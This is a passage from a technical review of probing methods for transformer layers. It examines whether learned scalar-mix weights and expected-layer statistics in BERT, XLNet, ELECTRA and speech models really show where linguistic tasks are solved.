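To see how predictions develop within single sentences, Tenney and colleagues collected the cumulative probes' outputs at every layer on texts labeled for five of the tasks: parts of speech, constituents, entities, semantic roles and coreference. Most labels were uninteresting, since the probe got 89% of the parts of speech right from layer 0. They therefore looked for sentences with more than one ambiguous label, meaning that the top-scoring label averaged a probability of at most 0.7 across all layers. They discussed two of these sentences in detail, and their poster gives the layers at which the predictions changed.

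The first example contains the words "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". The text is in lower case because the version of BERT used in the study lowercases its input. The probes initially labelled "toronto" as a place. By layers 2 to 3 they had identified it as the thing that someone "smoked", and over layers 3 to 7 the entity label changed from a place to an organisation, which is correct because the word refers to a baseball team. The semantic role settled before the entity type, which reverses the pipeline order.

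The second begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". "China today" is the name of a broadcaster, but the probes first labelled "today" as a common noun, a date and the time of an event. The part of speech changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity type changed to organisation in layers 4 to 5. In layers 6 to 9, the probes began to label "china today" as the agent of "blacked out".

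Tenney and colleagues conclude that the pipeline order holds on average, but that BERT often departs from it in individual cases and revises low-level decisions using high-level information. The two examples support the pipeline order better than they support the claim about revision. In the "china today" sentence, the changes happen in pipeline order, from part of speech to entity to role. In the "toronto" sentence, the role comes first, but the timing doesn't show that it caused the entity label to change. The probes for the two tasks were trained separately, and both labels may have depended on something else, such as the word "playoffs". The search also deliberately selected ambiguous sentences, so it doesn't show how often ordinary sentences break the order.

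"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" states two limits of its method. A probe may fail to detect a pattern that is in the network, and detecting a pattern doesn't show how the network uses it. The paper therefore recommends combining probes with studies of the model's behaviour.

### Dutch and multilingual BERT

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim applied the same method to Dutch text in *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020). They compared two 12-layer models, BERTje, which was trained only on Dutch, and mBERT, a multilingual BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. The tasks were parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference, and the first two each used one dataset from Wikipedia and another from news articles. At every layer, they trained one probe on that layer alone and another on a mix of it with all the layers below.

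They found roughly the same order of tasks as in English BERT. Their summary of the English result puts entities before dependencies, whereas Tenney and colleagues put parsing before entities, so the middle of the order is uncertain even in descriptions of the same experiment. The weights for parts of speech and dependencies were nearly the same on Wikipedia and news text, which shows that a mix doesn't merely reflect the peculiarities of one training set.

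In both models the weights peaked between layers 5 and 9 and then fell. De Vries and colleagues suggest they fell because BERT has to output specific word pieces, so its top layers may give up general information about a word to recover its exact identity. mBERT's peak came earlier than BERTje's on every task. They tentatively attribute this to mBERT's vocabulary, which covers so many languages that the model may need more layers to get back to specific word pieces. They didn't test either explanation.

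De Vries and colleagues also found that a single centre of gravity can misplace the peak, since the two match only if the weights form a roughly bell-shaped curve. The curves were smooth, although the probe's design doesn't specify which layers are neighbours. They take this as a sign that BERT adds and removes information gradually. But smooth curves alone are weak evidence about how the information develops, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and training would probably give them similar weights anyway.

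The gains from adding layers were mostly positive in the lower layers and stopped near the top. Some were negative, which de Vries and colleagues, like Tenney and colleagues, attributed to overfitting. The gains were sometimes very small. On entities, accuracy ranged from 97.9% to 99.1%, so all 12 layers together could add at most 1.2 points. Coreference accuracy varied more, from 63.0% to 72.9%, where guessing would score about 50%.

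Between some consecutive layers, the single-layer probe got worse while the cumulative probe improved. The higher layer seems to have added useful information while losing some that a lower layer still held. Tenney and colleagues had this pattern in mind when they rejected single-layer probes.

De Vries and colleagues then examined part-of-speech tagging tag by tag, using the 13 single-layer probes for each model. All 26 probes were right on 85% of the test words, which left 1,720 words that at least one probe got wrong. On these harder words, the layers behaved differently for different tags:

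- Scores for closed classes, which are small fixed sets of words such as determiners and pronouns, rose over the first six layers and then held steady.
- Nouns peaked early, while verbs kept improving for more layers.
- Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the upper layers, and the probes confused nouns with adjectives more often in the second half of the network than in the first.

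A word's predicted label could change more than once across the layers. "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") is an adjective, and BERTje's probes tagged it correctly in the lowest and highest layers but labeled it a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Some of these reversals must be chance, since 26 separately trained probes will disagree about borderline words. The differences between whole classes of words are more convincing, and they mean that even part-of-speech tagging, the first task in the pipeline, is not located in a single place in the network.

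De Vries and colleagues therefore advise combining several layers instead of using the best one. Their evidence shows that layers make different mistakes, which is necessary for a combination to help. It doesn't show how much combining helps, and for English BERT-base, Liu and colleagues found an average gain of about zero over the best single layer.

### How the labelling scheme changes the weights

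A probe for "semantic roles" depends on somebody's definition of a semantic role, and linguists have several. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, tested whether the choice affects which layers a probe relies on. They used mBERT with English and German data that carry three kinds of role label:

- PropBank gives numbered labels. In "John gave Mary a book", John is "Arg0". The lowest numbers have fairly consistent meanings across verbs, but the interpretation depends on the verb.
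- VerbNet uses about 30 roles with general definitions, such as Agent and Recipient, and groups verbs into classes by their grammatical behaviour.
- FrameNet groups verbs by the situation they describe and gives each situation its own roles. Buying, for instance, has a Buyer, a Seller and Money.

The English labels all apply to the same sentences, so any difference between the probes must come from the labels. The table shows how many labels each scheme has in the data and the probes' best accuracy on development data.

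| Scheme | Labels, English | Labels, German | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| VerbNet | 23 | 29 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| FrameNet | 189 | 300 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

They replaced the edge probe's two-layer classifier with a linear one, so that the probe would be less able to learn the task itself. They also gave the predicate (the verb) and the argument (the participant) separate scalar mixes, so the two spans no longer had to use the same layer weights.

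To compare tasks, they treated each task's mixing weights as a probability distribution and measured the KL divergence between the distributions. They compared the role probes with simpler "anchor" tasks, such as identifying the word itself or its grammatical relation to another word. In the worked example, the role probe has weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2). Its divergence from a dependency probe with weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) is 0.03, and from a word-identity probe with weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) it is 0.58. On this measure, the role probe uses the layers much as the dependency probe does. Unlike the centre of gravity, KL divergence compares the full distributions.

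The broad order was similar to the one in English BERT. Simple word-level tasks relied on low layers, and judging whether one sentence follows from another relied on high ones. For semantic roles, the argument's weights resembled those of the dependency probe under all three schemes.

The mixing weights for the predicate depended on the role scheme. In English, the PropBank probe used the same layers as the dependency probe, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes used lower layers, as the word-identity probes did. Kuznetsov and Gurevych link this to the fact that VerbNet and FrameNet roles depend on the verb's group, which the probe isn't given and has to infer from the verb. The VerbNet probe used somewhat higher layers than the FrameNet probe, which fits VerbNet's more grammatical way of grouping verbs.

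FrameNet is the most meaning-based of the three schemes, but its probe took information about the verb from lower layers than PropBank's did. This goes against a simple reading of the pipeline, in which more semantic tasks rely on higher layers. Kuznetsov and Gurevych instead see a pipeline on a smaller scale, since traditional systems for semantic roles also identify the verb's sense before labeling its arguments. A single mix shared by the verb and its argument, as in the original edge probe, would blend these two steps into one set of weights.

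The predicate weights for German PropBank resembled those for VerbNet and FrameNet, unlike the weights for English PropBank, even though both PropBanks use numbered labels. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to how the German corpus was labelled. Annotators first labelled it with FrameNet, and a later conversion to PropBank style kept the numbering consistent within each FrameNet group, so learning those groups would help the probe predict the labels. This explanation is plausible, but the German probes also had less training. They had 5,500 labelled arguments, compared with 23,900 in English, and made the same number of passes through the data, so their weights had about a quarter as many steps to move away from equal values.

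The study also helps interpret the near-uniform weights that Tenney and colleagues found for proto-roles. Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained a separate probe for each of 11 properties, such as whether a participant acted deliberately. The predicate weights again showed no clear preference for any layer. But for the argument, several properties typical of agents had weights like those of the dependency probe, probably because agents tend to be grammatical subjects. Tenney and colleagues probed all the properties together, with one set of mixing weights for both words, which may have hidden this pattern.

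### Do recent models show the same order?

Recent work on much larger models supports part of the order, mostly with methods other than mixing weights. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. They say their results partially confirm the emerging consensus that syntactic analysis is followed by semantic processing.

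Their method compares the nearest neighbours of hidden states instead of training a probe. For syntax, they collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". For meaning, they paired sentences with paraphrases that use different words and grammar. At each layer, they then measured how closely a sentence's nearest neighbours matched those of its partner. The measure is 0 when the two sets of hidden states are unrelated and 1 when the closest neighbours coincide.

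When Acevedo and colleagues joined the hidden states of the last six tokens in DeepSeek-V3, similarity stayed above 0.7 in every layer for sentences with matching grammar. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and fell clearly only at the last layer. Meaning therefore emerges later than grammar in DeepSeek-V3, but grammar has no separate stage that ends when meaning begins. The results were qualitatively the same in two smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b.

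They also estimated a syntactic direction for each sentence by averaging the hidden states of other sentences with the same grammar, and a semantic direction by averaging those of its translations into six languages. Removing the semantic direction barely affected the similarity between sentences with matching grammar, while removing the syntactic direction had a stronger effect on the similarity between paraphrases. If the two kinds of information belonged to separate stages, this asymmetry would fit a system in which meaning builds on grammar. However, the experiment alters stored hidden states and doesn't show how one layer computes the next.

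Grammar appears early partly because of how it is defined. Acevedo and colleagues define matching grammar as a matching sequence of parts of speech, and a probe can identify most parts of speech from a token embedding. High similarity in the first layers is therefore expected, and it is little evidence of when the model computes relations between distant words.

Models trained on computer code show a different pattern in their higher layers. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin and colleagues (2025) probed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for the parts of a program's syntax tree, the structure that a compiler builds when it reads code. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, then fell and recovered in the higher ones. Hidden states for programs that do the same thing were most similar in between, at layers 8 to 15 in the Llama model and 31 to 43 in the Qwen model. The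 order of syntax before meaning matches the pipeline, but the later recovery of syntax doesn't. Yin and colleagues suggest that the model needs syntax again to write valid code. This wouldn't apply to BERT, which fills in hidden words in existing text.

Results for older models don't all agree either. De Vries and colleagues cite a 2019 study of BERT by Jawahar and colleagues, which found surface features in the lower layers, syntactic features more in the middle and semantic features higher up, much as the pipeline predicts. But *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites a 2024 study by He and colleagues of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, which found grammatical features throughout the layers, in a pattern that varied with sentence complexity.

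## Does a large mixing weight mean that a layer matters?

A large mixing weight only sometimes means that a layer matters. The weight depends on how useful the layer is to the probe, but also on the length of the layer's vectors, how much of its information neighbouring layers share, and how long the probe trained. Researchers have compared the learned weights in speech models with the scores of separate classifiers on each layer, and found moderate agreement on most tasks and strong disagreement on one. Normalising the layers before mixing them removes the effect of vector length but does not fix the other problems. The centre of gravity has the same problems because it is computed from the mixing weights.

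### Layers with short vectors get large weights

Suppose a mix reads two layers, A and B, and B's hidden states have ten times the norm of A's. Each layer adds its weight times its vector to the mix, so the two layers contribute equal amounts when $s_A = 10\,s_B$. Since the weights sum to one, $s_B = 1/11 \approx 0.09$ and $s_A \approx 0.91$. Anyone who measured importance by the weights would conclude that layer A matters ten times as much as layer B.

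The same holds for any number of layers. If we multiply every hidden state in layer $\ell$ by a positive constant $c_\ell$, the probe's scores stay exactly the same with the new weights and scale

$$s'_\ell = \frac{s_\ell/c_\ell}{\sum_{k} s_k/c_k}, \qquad \gamma' = \gamma\sum_{k} \frac{s_k}{c_k}$$

We could turn any set of positive weights into any other, and so move their centre of gravity, by rescaling each layer's vectors, without changing any predictions. For example, if layer 0 of a 12-layer network has vectors a tenth as long as the rest and all 13 layers contribute equally, layer 0 gets a weight of 0.45 and every other layer gets 0.045. The centre of gravity is then 3.5, instead of the 6 we would expect from equal contributions.

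Training sometimes stops before the weights reach these values. After a short run from equal starting weights, layers A and B might both still have a weight near 0.5. Layer B would then supply about 91% of the mix's length, so layers with equal weights can contribute very unequally.

What matters to a linear probe is how much the reading $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}$ varies from token to token, and vector length is only a proxy for that variation. If a layer's vectors are long because they all share a large constant part, that part shifts every score equally and the bias $b$ absorbs it. Once the probe is trained, multiplying each mixing weight by the standard deviation of that layer's reading therefore gives a fairer comparison than the raw weights.

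### XLNet's embedding layer

Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, compared six ways of turning a span into one vector. They ran edge probes with a scalar mix on BERT, two of its relatives, and XLNet, a transformer with the same general layout as BERT that learned by predicting the words of a text in randomly permuted orders. On coreference, the probe on XLNet-large put its largest weight on layer 0 with the two span methods that worked best, even though coreference depends on context and layer 0 contains none. They described the result as odd and didn't explain it.

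Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* that XLNet's large mixing weight on layer 0 compensates for that layer's short vectors and isn't evidence that XLNet stores coreference information there. They fed the same 500 tokens to the base-size versions of BERT and XLNet, averaged the representation norms at each layer, and repeated this three times. BERT's norms stayed at about the same level throughout the network, while XLNet's layer 0 had a far smaller norm than any other layer. They add that even BERT's small differences in norm could affect conclusions drawn from the weights.

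They measured the norms in XLNet-base, but Toshniwal and colleagues reported weights for XLNet-large, so the explanation assumes that the two sizes have similar norms. Another result from Toshniwal and colleagues supports the explanation. When they replaced the learned weights with a plain average of the layers, the coreference score for XLNet-large fell by only 0.1 points on average. Short layer-0 vectors would contribute almost nothing to a plain average, so the probe seems to have had little need for them.

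As a remedy, Fayyaz and colleagues suggest normalising the hidden states just before mixing them, and they published mixing weights computed this way for all their networks. However, they drew their own conclusions from probing each layer separately rather than from these weights.

### Similar layers can trade weight

Neighbouring layers in a transformer have similar hidden states, so many different weightings give nearly the same probe. Write the upper layer of a neighbouring pair as $\mathbf{h}^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} + \boldsymbol{\delta}$, where $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the small difference between them. Moving an amount of weight $\varepsilon$ from the lower layer to the upper one changes the score by

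$$\Delta z = \gamma\,\varepsilon\;\mathbf{v}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

If the reading of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is typically a tenth as large as the reading of the layer itself, moving 0.2 of the total weight changes the scores by about 2%. Near the best weights, a change this small barely affects the training loss. A wide range of weightings therefore fits about equally well, and which one a probe learns depends on details of training.

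One of these details is the initial value of the raw weights. If two layers are nearly equal, their raw weights receive nearly equal updates, so weights that start equal tend to rise and fall together. If one started higher, it would tend to stay higher. Regularisation also matters, because a penalty on the raw weights and SuPar's layer dropping both push similar layers towards sharing the weight.

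The centre of gravity can depend a lot on how near-identical layers divide their weight. If layers 10 to 14 of BERT-large are near-copies with a combined weight of 0.6, putting all of it on layer 10 gives a centre 2.4 layers lower than putting it all on layer 14, though the two probes would make nearly the same predictions.

Toshniwal and colleagues compared learned layer weights with a plain average, which gives a rough idea of how little the exact weights can matter. XLNet's weights looked sharply peaked for some span methods, yet learning them gained almost nothing. Across the four large networks they tested, learned weights helped most when the probe pooled a span's tokens with attention, and these probes lost 0.6 points on average without them. SpanBERT-large lost about 1 point averaged over the span methods, so its weights seem to reflect a real preference for some layers. Peaked weights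 therefore can't by themselves show that the choice of layers matters to the probe, and a researcher has to check the score without learned weights. Similarly, Preiß's two hallucination probes weighted the top layers differently but had similar F1 scores.

### Weight on one layer also goes to the layers below it

Each transformer layer adds its update to the vector it receives through what researchers call a residual connection. If nothing else happens to the vector, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is a running sum of the token embedding and all the updates so far:

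$$\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{h}^{(0)} + \mathbf{u}^{(1)} + \mathbf{u}^{(2)} + \dots + \mathbf{u}^{(\ell)}$$

Putting this into the scalar mix and collecting the terms for each update gives

$$\mathbf{m} = \gamma\left(\mathbf{h}^{(0)} + \sum_{j=1}^{L} T_j\,\mathbf{u}^{(j)}\right), \qquad T_j = \sum_{\ell=j}^{L} s_\ell$$

The tail weight $T_j$ is the total mixing weight on layer $j$ and everything above it. The update that layer 3 adds is present in the hidden states of layers 3, 4, 5 and so on, so weight on any of those layers is also weight on that update. For the five-layer example used earlier to explain the centre of gravity, the tail weights are:

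| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Tail weight | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Layer 3 has the largest mixing weight, but the mix includes more of the updates from layers 1 and 2 than of the update from layer 3. In any scalar mix, an update's tail weight is the sum of the mixing weights for its own layer and every layer above it, so a later update can never have more weight than an earlier one. Even if all the mixing weight is on the top layer, a probe might depend entirely on something that layer 2 added and later layers left in place.

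The centre of gravity has a simple form in these terms. The weight $s_\ell$ appears in each of $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_\ell$, which is $\ell$ times, so

$$E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\ell\,s_\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{L} T_j$$

In the example, 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.5, the same as before. The centre of gravity is therefore the sum of the fractions of each update that the mix includes. A value of 12 for BERT-large could come from a mix that includes the first 12 updates in full and none of the others, or from one that includes all 24 at half strength.

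A large mixing weight is still somewhat informative, because $s_\ell = T_\ell - T_{\ell+1}$ is the drop in influence from layer $\ell$'s update to the next layer's. A high weight on layer 10 suggests that the probe does better with less of what the layers above 10 add. This fits Tenney, Das and Pavlick's observation that concentrated weights fell on or just after the last layers that improved the score.

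In BERT the running sum is only approximate, because each layer normalises the vector after adding to it. The normalisation rescales everything accumulated so far by a factor that varies from token to token, so earlier updates can shrink as they pass through later layers. If each layer shrank them by 10%, the update from layer 5 would have a coefficient of about 0.35 by layer 15, and the tail weights would overstate its share of the mix.

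### Probing each layer by description length

Fayyaz and colleagues preferred to train a separate probe on each layer, which removes the need to interpret weights. Because accuracy distinguishes layers poorly when nearly all of them score well, they used a measure from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020).

Minimum description length (MDL) turns probing into a problem of sending data. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for $N$ tokens, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With $K$ possible labels and no use of the hidden states, she needs $N\log_2 K$ bits. If they share a probe that gives label $y_i$ the probability $p(y_i \mid \mathbf{h}_i)$, an efficient code needs only

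$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(y_i \mid \mathbf{h}_i)$$

bits, so a confident and correct probe makes the message short. Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, however, and the message has to include the cost of getting it to him. A large or finely tuned probe costs more to send, which penalises a probe that has simply memorised the labels.

Voita and Titov estimate the full cost in two ways. Their variational code charges for the probe directly. It treats the probe's weights as random variables and adds the KL divergence between their distribution after training and a distribution fixed in advance. The online code never sends the probe. Alice sends a first small block of $t_1$ labels with the uniform code, and both sides train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to send the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and the process continues until Bob has all the labels:

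$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels in block } i+1)$$

Here $S$ is the number of blocks and $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $i$ blocks. A layer scores well if a probe can learn the task from few examples.

For example, sending 1,000 labels of four kinds takes 2,000 bits with the uniform code. With the online code, the first 100 labels take 200 bits. If a probe trained on those encodes the next 400 at 1 bit each, and a probe trained on all 500 encodes the rest at 0.4 bits each, the total is 800 bits. The usual summary is compression, the uniform code's length divided by the online code's length, which is 2.5 here. If another layer needed 1.5 bits per label for the middle 400 labels and the same 0.4 for the rest, its total would be 1,000 bits and its compression 2.0, a difference that comparing only the final probes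 would not show.

Voita and Titov tested description length on ELMo with part-of-speech tags and with random labels like those of Hewitt and Liang. At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real tags (93.7%), but the online code was longer for the random labels (302 kilobits) than for the real tags (173 kilobits). When they repeated this comparison with ten probe designs, accuracy at layer 0 ranked the two wrongly in eight cases and description length in none. Description length was also steadier across random seeds. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% against 97.48%), but its description length was clearly shorter with both.

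On all seven edge-probing tasks, the variational code was shorter for ELMo's layer 1 than for its layer 2. The online code was also shorter for layer 1 on five tasks, but slightly shorter for layer 2 on entities and relations. Tenney and colleagues found that layer 1 had the largest mixing weight on every task, so the mixing weights for ELMo are largely consistent with the results from separate probes.

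Fayyaz and colleagues used the online code to compare BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, which each have 12 layers. ELECTRA was trained to detect which words in a text another network had replaced. The table gives each network's highest compression on each of five edge-probing tasks, and the layer that reached it.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 15.25 (layer 8) | 14.13 (layer 6) | 16.15 (layer 8) |
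| Entities | 16.87 (layer 9) | 15.46 (layer 4) | 16.88 (layer 6) |
| Semantic roles | 13.94 (layer 7) | 13.32 (layer 4) | 14.44 (layer 7) |
| Coreference | 4.58 (layer 9) | 3.97 (layer 9) | 5.88 (layer 10) |
| Relations | 3.04 (layer 9) | 2.97 (layer 10) | 3.37 (layer 8) |

Of XLNet's 13 layers, layer 0 had the lowest compression on coreference, at 2.65. If XLNet-large is similar, its layer 0 was the worst single source of coreference information, even though it had the largest mixing weight in Toshniwal and colleagues' plots.

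Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that linguistic knowledge is in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. They support this with a centre of gravity that uses compression scores instead of mixing weights. For dependencies, their published scores give centres of 6.1 for XLNet, 6.5 for BERT and 6.7 for ELECTRA, where equal scores at every layer would give 6. These gaps are small because even layer 0 reaches a third or more of the peak compression, which pulls every centre towards the middle. BERT's centre for coreference is also 6.5, so this statistic doesn't separate parsing from coreference, although the mixing weights did.

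ELECTRA's best layer was higher than BERT's on one task, the same on two and lower on two, so the peaks don't show its information lying deeper either. ELECTRA differs more clearly in the top layers, where it loses less information. At layer 12, compression on dependencies was 13.62 for ELECTRA, 11.06 for BERT and 7.26 for XLNet. Fayyaz and colleagues, like de Vries and colleagues, suggest that the loss occurs because models have to recover exact words, whereas ELECTRA's task needs more context. Fayyaz and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on each layer for three other language tasks, and the useful layers were again early in XLNet, in the middle in BERT and late in ELECTRA.

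Separate probes still miss information spread over several layers, which was Tenney, Das and Pavlick's objection to them. On coreference and relations, a probe on a scalar mix had a higher F1 with XLNet than with BERT, although BERT's best layer had higher compression than XLNet's. This may be because XLNet's layers complement one another more, though F1 and compression also measure different things.

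### Learned weights against single-layer scores in speech models

Speech research offers the most direct tests of mixing weights, because a standard way to evaluate a speech network is to freeze it and train a small model on a learned weighted sum of its layers. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024) describes SUPERB, a benchmark that does this for 33 networks on 15 tasks. Several studies had used the learned weights to judge which layers matter, and the paper also tests that practice.

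The evaluation was the first to find that differences in scale between layers can affect their weights. In the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, the last layer has much smaller values than the others and gets an extremely large weight. But tests on single layers showed that wav2vec 2.0's last layer contains little useful information. The evaluation suggests that the weights may both equalise the layers' scales and pick out the informative layers.

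The researchers then normalised each hidden state before the weighted sum and trained again. Normalising didn't affect performance on the tasks, as we'd expect if the original weights and scale already made up for the differences in length. They also trained a separate model on every odd-numbered layer and compared the layers' scores with their weights from the normalised runs. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings of the layers are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

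| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Recognising phonemes (speech sounds) | 0.39 |
| Identifying the speaker | 0.49 |
| Recognising emotion | 0.37 |
| Converting one voice to another | −0.69 |
| Removing background noise | 0.71 |

Even with scale no longer an issue, the weights only weakly indicated which layers performed well on three tasks, and on voice conversion larger weights tended to go to worse layers. On speaker identification, the layer with the largest weight was not the best layer in either network examined, wav2vec 2.0 Large or HuBERT Large. The weights also changed abruptly between neighbouring layers whose scores changed smoothly, which could happen if weight can shift between similar layers. The evaluation recommends testing layers one at a time. *VARAN* (2025), a method for fine-tuning speech networks, summarises the earlier work as showing that the weights don't correlate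 with layer performance, a claim that is too strong for four of these five tasks.

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, found closer agreement between a layer's weight in an ordinary weighted sum and its score alone, with an average rank correlation of 0.66 over ten pairs of task and network. They also measured how closely each layer's vectors track the identity of the spoken word, using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions in two sets of vectors that correlate most strongly. This measure doesn't use the task, yet its rank correlation with the layers' task scores was 0.90, so it predicted the useful layers better than the learned weights, which were trained on the task.

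A layer's score when probed alone is also an imperfect standard. In Pasad and colleagues' experiments, the models on layers 22 and 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 network failed to train on speech recognition, although CCA suggested that both layers held a fair amount of phonetic information. And a good layer may need only a small weight if its neighbour provides the same information. So a low correlation between weights and scores doesn't prove that the weights are a poor guide to what the mix uses, but it does mean that we can't infer from them how much information each layer contains.

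Mixing weights agreed best with layer performance on tasks that depend on the sound itself, where low layers have a clear advantage. *Investigating self-supervised learning for speech enhancement and separation* (2022) found that separating overlapping speakers got steadily worse with depth in HuBERT Large, with the first layer 4.21 decibels better than the last. Lower layers generally had higher weights in most of the networks in that study, but the best single layer for removing noise was the 12th. *Boosting Self-Supervised Embeddings for Speech Enhancement* (2022) reports a correlation of at least 0.85 between layer weights and the distance between a layer's vectors for clean and noisy versions of the same speech. This explains what the weights follow, but it doesn't show that the heavily weighted layers work best, because the distance isn't a task score.

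Weights also depend on what the mix was trained to do. *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement* (2026) found that a mix trained to reconstruct clean sound gave most weight to layer 0, although phonetic information peaked in the upper layers. A second set of weights, chosen to maximise phonetic information, favoured the upper layers of the same networks. Layer 0 is rich in acoustic detail, so its large weight makes sense for reconstruction, but it doesn't show where the networks store phonetic information. In *Auto-Landmark* (2024), where the task was to detect abrupt changes in the speech signal, the weights on wav2vec 2.0 peaked at layers 16 to 18, although the lower layers also kept significant weight. This roughly agrees with earlier studies, which had placed phonetic information around layer 18.

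### A learned mix can miss the best layer in text models

Recent text models give similar indirect evidence. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned mix of all layers with single layers in 191 combinations of text encoder and task. Each probe read the vector of a special token at the start of the input. The average score was 0.715 for the best layer chosen in hindsight, 0.692 for the last layer and 0.683 for the mix. The mix can imitate any single layer, but on average training didn't find weights that did even as well as the last layer.

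The study didn't compare the mixing weights with the scores of individual layers, so we can't tell whether the weights favoured the wrong layers or the probes overfitted. A method that used the geometry of unlabelled hidden states to pick one layer scored 0.697, also ahead of the mix. It did better than the mix at classifying single sentences (0.740 against 0.720) and rating how similar two sentences are (0.657 against 0.620), and the two were level at classifying sentence pairs.

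The best layer also depended on how the probe summarised a text. It was early in 61.1% of runs when the probe averaged the vectors of all the tokens, and late in 66.8% of runs when the probe used the special token's vector. A layer can therefore matter a lot to one probe and little to another on the same network, so a set of mixing weights applies only to the probe that learned it.

### What normalisation repairs

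Normalising every layer to the same length removes the most misleading cases, such as the huge weights on XLNet's layer 0 and on the last layers of large speech networks. It has little downside, and on SUPERB it didn't change task performance. Two versions are in use. SUPERB's version rescales each token's vector separately, which discards any information in the vector's length. AllenNLP's version, described earlier, keeps that information but leaves the vectors of unusual tokens long.

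Neither version equalises the part of each layer that the probe reads. Suppose two normalised layers carry the same signal, but it accounts for 4% of the variance in the first and 1% in the second, where a few very large entries make up most of the vector's length. The probe's readings are then twice as large in the first layer. For the layers to contribute equally, their weights must be 0.33 and 0.67, so the layer with the weaker signal gets the larger weight. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the probe's readings from that layer corrects for this.

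The remaining problems have nothing to do with length. Similar layers can still trade weight after normalisation, and a short training run still leaves the weights near their starting values. The residual connections also remain, since a normalised layer 10 still contains what layers 1 to 9 added. Normalisation even complicates the tail weights, because each layer's divisor now enters the sum. If layer $\ell$ has been divided by $n_\ell$, the coefficient of update $j$ becomes

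$$\sum_{\ell=j}^{L}\frac{s_\ell}{n_\ell}$$

and the centre of gravity no longer equals the total amount of updating in the mix.

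## Does the expected layer show where a task is solved?

The expected layer shows only roughly where a task is solved. It measures how far up the network a probe keeps improving, which depends on the test examples as well as the task. Changing only the lengths of the test examples can reverse the order of two tasks. Tenney and colleagues' expected layers closely follow the pipeline order, but for most of their tasks the largest gain comes at layer 1, so a task that seems to come later is usually one whose smaller gains continue further up the network. Conditional probing, which measures what a layer adds to the word embeddings, fixes some of these problems but hasn't produced a stable order of tasks either.

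### What moves the average

Suppose the cumulative probes for a network with layers 0 to 4 score 80, 84, 90, 91 and 91. The gains are 4, 6, 1 and 0, so the expected layer is 19/11, or about 1.73. If the last probe scores 89 instead, the final gain is −2 and the expected layer falls to 11/9, or about 1.22, even though the gains at layers 1 to 3 are the same.

Rearranging the formula shows why the top layer has so much influence. If $S_\ell$ is the score of the probe on layers 0 to $\ell$, then

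$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\frac{S_L - S_\ell}{S_L - S_0}$$

Each fraction is the share of the total gain that the probe still lacks at layer $\ell$. In the first example the shares are 11/11, 7/11, 1/11 and 0, which again add up to 1.73. The top score $S_L$ appears in every fraction, so an error in it affects every term of the sum. A small error in $S_L$ changes the expected layer by about $(L - E_\Delta)/(S_L - S_0)$ layers per point, which is why a drop of 0.2 points lowered it by about 0.4 layers in the earlier BERT-large example.

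The expected layer is even more sensitive to score errors on tasks with small gains. On Dutch entities, the scores of de Vries and colleagues' cumulative probes varied by only 1.2 points. In a 12-layer network with that total gain and an expected layer of 4, an error of 0.1 points in the top score would move the expected layer by about two thirds of a layer.

Easy examples also dominate the average. Suppose a probe gets 200 examples wrong using only layer 0. Adding layer 1 corrects 180 of them, and the other 20 are corrected only when layer 15 is added. The expected layer is (180 × 1 + 20 × 15)/200 = 2.4, although no example was corrected at layer 2 or 3. This average gives almost no information about where the network handles the hard cases.

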